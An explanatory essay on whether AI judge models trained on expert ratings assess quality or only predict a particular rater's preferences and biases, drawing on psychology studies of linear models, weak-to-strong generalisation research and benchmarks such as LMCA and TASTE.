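Psychologists have found that a model of a person can judge more accurately than the person. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings of 861 psychiatric patients by 29 clinical psychologists. The clinicians rated each patient from least to most psychotic on an 11-step scale, using the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against it.

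Goldberg built a linear model of each clinician, which is a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He chose the weights that best reproduced the clinician's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. Psychologists call this method judgemental bootstrapping. Although each model was built only to predict its clinician, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians' ratings, and 86% of the models did better than the clinician they imitated. When Goldberg built the models on one-seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better 79% of the time.

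If the models did better than the clinicians because they removed noise, modelling a judgement with little noise shouldn't improve it. Goldberg tested this with the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of it had a correlation of 0.33. The average was also more accurate than the typical model of a single clinician, presumably because averaging cancels some of each clinician's bias as well as the noise. Averaging can't cancel a bias that all the clinicians share, though. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

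### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with an equation from the lens model, the psychologist Egon Brunswik's picture of judgement. A judge can't see the truth directly and has to infer it from cues, as the clinicians inferred a diagnosis from test scores. One can fit one linear model that predicts the truth from the cues, and another that predicts the judge's ratings from the same cues. The judge's accuracy is then

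$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between the truth and the best linear prediction of it from the cues, so it measures how predictable the truth is.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the best linear prediction of them, so it measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule.
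- $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge notices something valid that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

Replacing the judge with the linear model of the judge sets $R_s$ to 1, which removes the second term and leaves an accuracy of $G R_e$. The model's consistency improves accuracy, but the model lacks any insight that $C$ measured.

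For the typical clinician in Goldberg's study, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. The model's accuracy was therefore $0.68 \times 0.46$, or 0.31. The clinician's inconsistency lowered this to about 0.24, and insight that the model lacked added about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29, close to the clinicians' actual average. The editor's figures fit the same equation. If the cues completely determine quality and everything the linear models leave out is noise, then $R_e$ is 1 and $C$ is 0, so her accuracy is 0.89 for her weights times 0.85 for her consistency, or 0.76.

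A judge can have a low $R_s$ and still be consistent. For example, an editor might always mark down a news report for a missing source but never a memoir, and a weighted sum can't describe that rule. A language model could learn it from her marks, so it may keep some of the insight that Goldberg's models lost.

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) pooled results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers (the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks). People's judgements had an average correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and models of the same people had 0.64. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' figure as $G R_e$ instead of testing the models on new cases, which may overstate the models' accuracy. People's average consistency was 0.80, so their judgements contained plenty of noise that a model could remove.

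The gain is smaller for experts than for novices. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which people received feedback, and found that models beat the people they imitated in 42 of 52 tasks. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. One possible reason is that $C$ is higher for experts. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, it averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices. The predictor's gain of 0.13 in the invented editor example is therefore high for an experienced judge.

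### How little it takes to beat a judge

Goldberg thought that a model of a person judges better than the person because it keeps their sound policy and removes their inconsistency in applying it. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tested whether the person's policy mattered. If the model does better because it captures expertise, it should also beat a formula with weights chosen at random.

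One of the cases was Dawes's own 1971 study of admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. Faculty later rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty ratings, although this figure is based on only 23 of the students because the committee kept changing its scale slightly. A model of the committee reached 0.25. A formula that put a student's test score, college grades and college's selectivity on a common scale and added them up reached 0.48.

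Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had also generated 10,000 formulas for each of five tasks, with random weights whose signs they chose so that every cue counted in the sensible direction. These are the average correlations with the right answers:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
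| Illinois students predicting grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students predicting grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon admissions | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Estimating the value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both. So the models' success in these studies doesn't show that they had captured any of the judges' expertise beyond whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

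Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, found the same thing in hiring. Psychologists had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, then given each an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights, the same for every candidate in a dataset, and repeated this 10,000 times. These formulas reliably predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did. In two of the three datasets, the psychologists' accuracy was within the range produced by drawing new random weights for each candidate.

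If random weights can beat trained psychologists, a model that is trained on an editor's marks and beats her may not have learned much. It might have learned only that evidence, clarity and good prose count in an essay's favour, and then applied this more consistently than she does. It could therefore outperform her without imitating her closely or reading the essays carefully.

But people chose the cues that the random formulas used. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated each case's overall severity. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features they had coded did predict survival. In the streetlight essay, the decisive feature is the table about the next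 town, and the editor never responds to tables. A model therefore can't learn from her marks that tables matter, and applying her standards more consistently won't reveal the flaw.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Machine-learning researchers later met the same question in their work on weak-to-strong generalisation, which is meant to show what would happen if people graded the work of a very advanced AI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with small language models in the role of the people. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

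$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{large model trained on correct answers} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A student that does no better than its supervisor gets 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen the correct answers gets 1.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On 22 standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is the closest of the three kinds of task to what judge models do.

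Burns and colleagues also found that, in many cases, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. A student gives the same answer on 66 of those 70 and repeats 18 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. The student beats the supervisor by getting 78 questions right, but it agrees with the supervisor on 84. A student that was always right would agree on only 70. When agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student must be repeating more of the supervisor's mistakes than it makes on questions the supervisor got right.

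Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although their training rewarded copying. But when the student was much stronger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it started to learn the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen every example once.

In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled which kind of error the supervisor made. They trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers that a language model produced while reading science questions. The supervisor used only some of these numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. Trained on the supervisor's labels, the student did little better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues then replaced those labels with correct answers and flipped enough of them at random to match the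 supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. Finally, they added random flips to the supervisor's original labels, and the student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips, because it removed the noise but kept the bias, as the perfect predictor of the editor does.

Bias can sometimes be averaged out like noise. In the main experiments the supervisors were programs whose performance didn't vary from day to day, so nearly all their errors would have recurred if they had answered the same question again. Many of those errors were still hard for a student to learn, perhaps because they depended on odd details of a question, so the student could average them out. A model of the editor may likewise drop some of her lapses because they are too rare or too strange to learn from 1,000 marks. It can then be more accurate than even her average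 verdict without being trained to find her mistakes.

An addition to the training provides better evidence of something like independent judgement. It rewarded students for being confident in their own answers, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisors and the largest student, it raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mostly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases the student matched the correct answers more closely than the labels it had trained on, so it must have been drawing on what it had learned before the supervisor was involved.

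Burns and colleagues warn that models may find it easier to outperform small-model supervisors than human ones. A language model has read a huge amount of human opinion, so it probably represents human errors well, including the editor's weakness for prose, but it may not have learned to represent the errors of a small language model.

### Chess players who outvote themselves

An experiment with chess showed more directly how a model trained to imitate people can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to continue the written records of human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data didn't include the players' ratings or the rules of chess.

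The models' playing strength depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely moves. At a temperature close to zero, a model almost always plays the most likely move. At that setting, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data.

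They explain it as a majority vote. Lowering the temperature makes a model favour the most common move, which removes individual players' errors but makes the model repeat errors that most players share. If 60% of players find the right move in a position and the other 40% make various blunders, a model that copies this mixture plays the right move 60% of the time, while a model that picks the most common move always plays it. But if 60% of players fall into the same trap, the model that picks the most common move always falls into it, while the one that copies the mixture avoids it 40% of the time.

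Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that exactly copies the experts' mix of moves can't do better than the best of those experts. A model that picks the most likely move can beat a single expert who errs at random, or a group of experts who are each good at different things. This improvement therefore requires errors that differ. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less diverse data.

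The same method works with ratings. A judge model that assigns probabilities to the digits 0 to 9 can output the most likely digit instead of drawing one at random. This gives the editor's most typical rating and leaves out her occasional unusual ones. If the model has learned from many editors, it gives the most common rating among them, even for essays that most of them misjudge.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student model outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. It also confirms that too much training makes a student fit its teacher's errors. The assumptions matter because a student that contradicted the editor at random would often disagree with her without judging any better.

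We can't tell from the size of a model's disagreement with the editor whether it is only predicting her ratings or also correcting her bias. Her ratings have an average squared error of 0.75, of which 0.25 is bias and 0.5 is noise. On the same measure, the perfect predictor disagrees with her by 0.5 and is better than her by 0.5, because it removes her noise. The perfect judge disagrees with her by 0.75 and is better by 0.75, because it removes her bias as well. But a model that removed all of her bias and only half of her noise would also disagree with her by 0.5 and be better by 0.5, and it would give the streetlight essay a rating close to 4.

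## How closely do models match expert raters, and what does the match show?

We can stipulate how much of an imaginary editor's rating is quality, bias or noise, but nobody knows the amounts for real experts. Researchers can, however, ask several experts to rate the same work, then compare how much a model disagrees with one expert to how much the experts disagree with each other. Cooper and colleagues did this with the dataset now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which contains the Aunt Dahlia proof.

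### What LMCA measures

The version of LMCA that Cooper and colleagues described in 2025 has 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by language models. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and the next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211. Cooper is therefore the reference rater for most of the dataset, meaning her ratings count as the right answers. A short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and some take more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*.

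Raters follow a long rubric and give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores for two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia proof. One is the mistaken objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The other attacks premise 2 by pointing out that "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" supports the conclusion only if it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

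| Dimension | What it measures | Premise 1 critique, Cooper | Premise 1 critique, Claude Opus 4 | Premise 2 critique, Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
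| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Opus 4 matched Cooper's scores on every dimension that a reader can assess without deciding whether the objection is right, but it got the other three wrong.

Cooper and colleagues use two agreement scores, and lower is better for both. The weighted ranking error compares pairs of critiques of the same position. The error is 0 if the model orders a pair as the expert does, the difference between the expert's two overall ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it ties them. Ranking the premise 1 critique above the premise 2 critique would therefore give an error of 1, while reversing two critiques that Cooper rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give an error of only 0.02. The final error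 is the average over the pairs for each position and then over positions. GPT-5 had the lowest error of the models in the 2025 comparison, at 0.080, and random ratings got 0.173.

A ranking doesn't show how high the ratings are. If Opus 4 had given the premise 2 critique 0.95, its 0.9 for a worthless critique would not have hurt its ranking score. But on measures that do take the level into account, a rater can score well without telling good critiques from bad ones. The average overall rating in the dataset is a bit over 0.3, and only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error than a program that gives every critique that average.

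The other score, which Cooper and colleagues call the custom weighted loss, uses all seven dimensions. For a reasonably clear critique, it is

$$0.5\,\Delta_{\text{overall}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{centrality}\times\text{strength}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{clarity}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{correctness}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{dead weight}} + 0.05\,\Delta_{\text{single issue}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the size of the gap between the two raters' scores. It multiplies centrality by strength because it is often unclear whether a critique makes a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. For the premise 1 critique, Opus 4's loss against Cooper is $0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73$. Chi Nguyen, another of the experts, gave the critique 0.1 for strength and 0.05 overall, so her loss against Cooper is only 0.045.

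### GPT-5 and the other experts

Three experts each rated more than 100 of the critiques that Cooper had rated. The table shows their average loss against her first ratings, with GPT-5's loss on the same critiques.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's loss against Cooper | GPT-5's loss against Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
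| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three experts agreed with Cooper more closely than GPT-5 did. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models of 2025 were getting close to expert performance but hadn't reached it. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap came from GPT-5's mistakes, because the experts work together and helped to develop the dataset. They may share some of Cooper's habits, and a model without those habits would agree with her less. But Opus 4 was plainly wrong about Aunt Dahlia, and Cooper and colleagues call that mistake fairly typical.

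In a smaller test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They first rated the critiques without seeing each other's ratings, then spent seven or eight hours in discussion. They were told to change a rating in response to an argument, but not only because others disagreed. GPT-5's loss was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.169 against the average of everyone's final ratings.

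Many kinds of model, including pure imitators, would come out closer to the average of several considered ratings than to one person's first rating, because the average contains less noise. The perfect predictor of the magazine editor, for example, is closer to true quality than to her next rating, which contains fresh noise. So this result doesn't settle whether GPT-5 was doing something other than reproducing Cooper's first impressions, slips included.

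Cooper and colleagues also gave GPT-5 no examples of Cooper's ratings, only a simple prompt that described the overall score. If GPT-5 was predicting anyone's ratings, it was probably predicting those of philosophers in general. A model that does this should match a panel's average better than one panellist's first rating does, for the same reason that a forecast of three critics' majority view matches that view better than a single critic does.

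The uncertainty is also large. The 95% intervals overlap, running from about 0.14 to 0.20 for the discussed average and from 0.17 to 0.24 for Cooper's first ratings. Because the critiques are the same in both cases, an interval for the difference would be more informative. A sharper test would use only the critiques on which discussion changed Cooper's mind. Those are conflict items, and a model that agreed with her later view would at least have avoided repeating her initial mistakes.

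Every expert's first ratings were still closer to the final average than GPT-5's were, with the experts' losses between 0.081 and 0.127. This comparison favours the experts somewhat, since each expert's own final ratings are part of the average.

The discussion resolved most of the large disagreements, but three remained. In one case, the position text argues that poverty limits people's ability to use their freedom but not the freedom itself. The critique compares a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated this critique 0.35, and the other three experts rated it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison is, so it isn't clear that any of them made a mistake. A judge model that rated the critique 0.7 would be wrong by Cooper's standard, even though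 its rating would be close to those of the other three experts.

The discussion also provided some evidence that the experts were rating the arguments, not just endorsing conclusions they liked. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. A model would therefore need to know more than the raters' positions to match ratings like these.

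### The ceiling

Epoch AI reports LMCA results as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The dataset has grown to 1,461 critiques with 2,140 ratings. At most 679 critiques can therefore have a second rating, so for at least 782 of them the average is a single rating, nearly always Cooper's.

Based on how well the experts agree with one another, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that a model with the best possible ratings would score about 85. A model could score 100 only by reproducing the noise in the experts' ratings.

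An estimate of this kind treats everything peculiar to one expert as noise, including tastes that never change. In the editor example, two raters with separate biases have a correlation of 0.57. The usual formula takes the square root, giving a ceiling of 0.76. The perfect judge scores 0.76, but the perfect predictor of the editor scores 0.85. A model trained on Cooper's ratings could likewise pass 85 by learning her tastes, so a score well above that ceiling would be a warning sign.

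LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (±2.1), against an estimated ceiling of 91 for the whole Index. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected LMCA to start saturating about a year later.

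The Index can rise without models matching human ratings more closely, because two-fifths of it doesn't use those ratings. DTBench scores have little room left to improve, since Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of the questions correctly, whereas the top LMCA scores were still well below 85.

### Matching by style

A model can also match the experts without judging the arguments or predicting anyone. In LMCA, critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on the dataset just by picking up on differences like these. The raters couldn't see where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a language model had written it, so writing style may have influenced their ratings too.

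*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* fine-tuned five copies of Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, each with a different split of the critiques into training and test sets. All five had a lower ranking error on the held-out critiques than the original model. Training closed about half of the gap between the original and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. In one test set, the expert rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or below. The original model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none of them that high. For human-written critiques that the expert rated equally low, the share fell from 10% to zero.

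The original model may have rated fluent, confident prose as good argument, as the magazine editor does. How the researchers built LMCA may also explain part of the 29%. They had language models write many critiques and kept some that judge models disagreed about or rated highly, so the dataset contains disproportionately many weak critiques that judge models overrate.

Training might have taught the model only to mark down anything that sounds machine-written. To check, the researchers had the trained copies rate reworded versions of the critiques, and the copies kept their advantage over the original model. On Mandarin translations, two of the five copies at first did worse than the original model, possibly because training had stopped too early. When the researchers trained one copy for twelve passes through the data instead of three, its error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from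 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin. The original model's error on the same critiques was 0.111 in English and 0.098 in Mandarin.

These results rule out the idea that the model had just memorised the wording of good and bad critiques. The model could still be relying on superficial cues that survive rewording, such as the number of objections or a generic point that any language model would raise. It could also be predicting the evaluator's preferences, because Cooper's tastes in content would survive translation too. For example, one of the most common causes of large disagreements among the LMCA raters was how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. A model that had learned exactly how much detail Cooper demands would benefit in both Mandarin and English.

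A cross-rater test would help here. The researchers don't report one, though LMCA already contains the ratings it would need. They could train the model on Cooper's ratings alone and check whether its match with Oesterheld's ratings of the held-out critiques improves as much as its match with Cooper's. The test should use the ratings Oesterheld gave before any discussion with Cooper.

### When experts barely agree

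LMCA's raters agree well compared with people who rate research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked 10 AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. At the start, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

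The researchers also said how confident they were. The table shows how often they agreed with someone from the other pair, before and after the discussions.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, but it did make strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. Baig and colleagues checked whether this came only from pooling two opinions, by averaging each confident researcher's first score with the discussion partner's. That gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have added something. In 17% of the disagreements, the main cause was that somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. Other disagreements are harder to resolve by talking, such as the 23% that came from different expectations about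 how techniques or future AIs would behave, and the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often the same proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and other researchers agreed with the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate often compares one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

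The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen preference on 60% of the pairs, and the other models scored between 41% and 59%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so only Fable 5's was statistically distinguishable from chance, and only narrowly. The 77% comes from pairs chosen because people were likely to agree on them, and the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. The gap is still evidence that these models didn't share the researchers' preferences, even in clear cases.

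Even if a model matched the expert raters, the benchmark couldn't show whether it was judging the proposals or predicting the raters' preferences. The main prompt tells the model to set aside its own taste and predict how a particular researcher would rate the proposals, though it describes only the group of researchers and gives no information about the individual's preferences. Baig and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for the model's own judgement. Fable 5 had an agreement score of 60% under both prompts, while Claude Opus 5 scored 51% under the main prompt and 62% under the other. So even if each model did exactly what the prompt asked, a score of 60% could come from either prediction or judgement.

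One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the chosen preference, so these pairs are something like conflict items. On these pairs, a model that followed what researchers have in common should mostly side against the chosen preference, while a model that predicted the individual well should mostly side with it. Fable 5 sided with it on 9 of the 16 (56%), which is too close to half to favour either explanation.

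Some of the models' disagreements with the researchers were simple mistakes. Baig and colleagues generated the proposals to answer questions about AI safety, but the rubric said to ignore how well a proposal answered its question. When two proposals answered the same question, models often chose the one that answered it better, and Fable 5 was right on only 31% of these pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

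Other disagreements were about how much each quality matters. Baig and colleagues asked models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. Fable 5's answers about novelty correlated at 0.36 with the researchers' preferences but only 0.12 with its own. Its answers about importance correlated at 0.23 with the researchers' preferences and 0.75 with its own. In lens-model terms, Fable 5 could detect a cue that the researchers rewarded but gave it little weight. This lowers its agreement score whether or not the researchers are right to value novelty so much.

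More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at the lowest effort setting and 60% at the highest. It was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. In the 2025 tests on LMCA, turning on a model's reasoning mode made little difference. An improvement with more reasoning suggests that a model is doing more than reacting to surface features, but predicting what a particular researcher would say can also take a lot of reasoning.

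### Looking up the researcher

Baig and colleagues also gave models examples of the researchers' past scores, rankings and comments, with mixed results. With the rubric in the prompt, adding examples raised the score of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, from 59% to 66% and that of GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54%, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. If the models had used the examples to learn what makes a good proposal, the examples should have helped more consistently.

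The models also had to justify each answer in about 100 words, and many of these justifications openly describe predicting the evaluator's preferences. In one case, the model wrote that researcher R1 usually gives a 3, drops to a 2 for ideas that rely heavily on synthetic data, and occasionally gives a 4 for work such as concrete security measurements. It cited R1's score of 2 for a proposal with a similar structure, and chose the other proposal as a slightly better fit for R1's taste. The justification barely addressed whether either project would make AI safer. Baig and colleagues saw models regularly look up which techniques a researcher likes instead of assessing whether a project is important or feasible, so they left the examples out of the main benchmark.

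The magazine editor's model might do the same with her 1,000 marks. But the models in the TASTE trial were following instructions, because the prompt told them to predict the researcher's verdicts and to study the examples for the researcher's taste. The trial shows that models can predict a particular rater's verdicts from that rater's record, though the predictions may be crude. It doesn't show that a model would do this if a prompt asked only which proposal was better. A model's written justification also isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer.

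### Judging with the author's eyes

A much larger study found weak agreement in the natural and social sciences. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had language models propose hypotheses based on recent papers. They asked the papers' authors to rate how novel, feasible and probable each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

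Bao and colleagues then gave the same rubric to three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and the models tended to score almost everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. Telling a model to adopt the scientist's persona, based on the scientist's own ideas, usually helped, but not by much. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

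It is hard to say how bad a correlation of 0.35 is without an agreement ceiling. The scientists were rating ideas about their own papers, so a colleague's ratings couldn't easily serve as a comparison. Bao and colleagues used peer review instead, and found that reviewers agree 61% of the time on which of two conference submissions is better.

They also trained a model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best ready-made reward model, which wasn't trained on these ratings, scored between 49% and 55% across all fields. As with the fine-tuned LMCA judge, a modest amount of expert data produced a much closer match.

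The closer match may come partly from reproducing the scientists' biases. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and rated them as more probable and feasible, though less novel. Some of this preference may be justified, since the scientists had usually gathered evidence for their own hypotheses. But a model that learned to guess a scientist's hypothesis from the paper's background could use that guess to better match the ratings of probability, feasibility and novelty, without assessing the new idea on its merits. The 69% doesn't measure how much of the match comes from such guesses.

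### Ratings with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some human ratings don't express a stable preference, so a model has little to match. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion about and make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

Their most striking example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, the user says hello, and the chatbot returns the greeting and offers to help. A model that predicted this person's average rating would predict about 53, which minimizes the squared error. But 53 isn't this person's opinion of the greeting. The formula for the editor's ratings, $R = Q + B + N$, assumes that a stable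 opinion remains when the noise averages out, and this person may not have one.

Other ratings depend on the wording. In a second dataset, one person rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Two requests asked, in different words, how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and the person rated one 100 and the other 0. If such reactions to wording recur, a judge model could learn them, which would raise its agreement score.

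Ghafouri and colleagues also found that unreliable ratings skew the results rather than cancel out. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as less harmful than the more consistent half did, by about 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. They leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

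Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they also appear among people who passed attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the item. An unstable preference can still be a preference, however. Someone who chooses answer A over answer B three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from real considerations, but not for ratings of something like a greeting.

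Their evidence doesn't show that most ratings are meaningless. They classified 57% of the unstable ratings in PRISM as reflecting no real attitude, but they had selected those 44 cases for being inconsistent. When people in the second dataset rated two requests with the same meaning, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time.

LMCA's experts spend several minutes on a critique and can usually explain their ratings, so the problem should be smaller there. Some have also rated the same critique more than once without discussing it in between, so it would be possible to measure how stable their ratings are. But even these experts had trouble choosing precise ratings between about 0.2 and 0.8. When two of them differed by less than 0.3 in that range, they sometimes found no concrete reason for the difference. Near the ends of the scale, they could usually find a reason through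 discussion, even for a difference as small as 0.01 versus 0.1. Matching Cooper's 0.5 where another expert would say 0.65 therefore shows very little about a model, while giving the premise 1 critique a 0 shows more, because anyone can check that the critique is wrong.

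## Does the verdict change when the evaluator or the instructions change?

An agreement score doesn't show what a model's ratings depend on. To find out, researchers can keep the essay the same and change something else, such as who is asking, what the question is or which rubric the model gets. They can also test the model on essays that the evaluator misjudged. Most of these tests only require prompting the model.

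### Changing who is asking

The developer of the magazine's model could give it the streetlight essay twice, once with a prompt adding that the reader loves elegant prose and once with a prompt adding that the reader has no patience for it. A model that judges the essay should give it about the same mark both times, while a model that predicts the reader's preferences should give it a higher mark when the reader loves elegant prose.

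Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so their ratings can vary even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose, hypothetically, that the developer collects 20 ratings with each prompt. They average 7.4 for the reader who loves elegant prose and 5.9 for the other reader, and within each set the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9. If the prompts made no difference, the two averages would typically differ by about

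$$0.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20}} \approx 0.28.$$

The actual difference is 1.5, more than five times what chance would typically produce, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With only one rating per prompt, chance would typically produce a difference of about 1.3, so 1.5 would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

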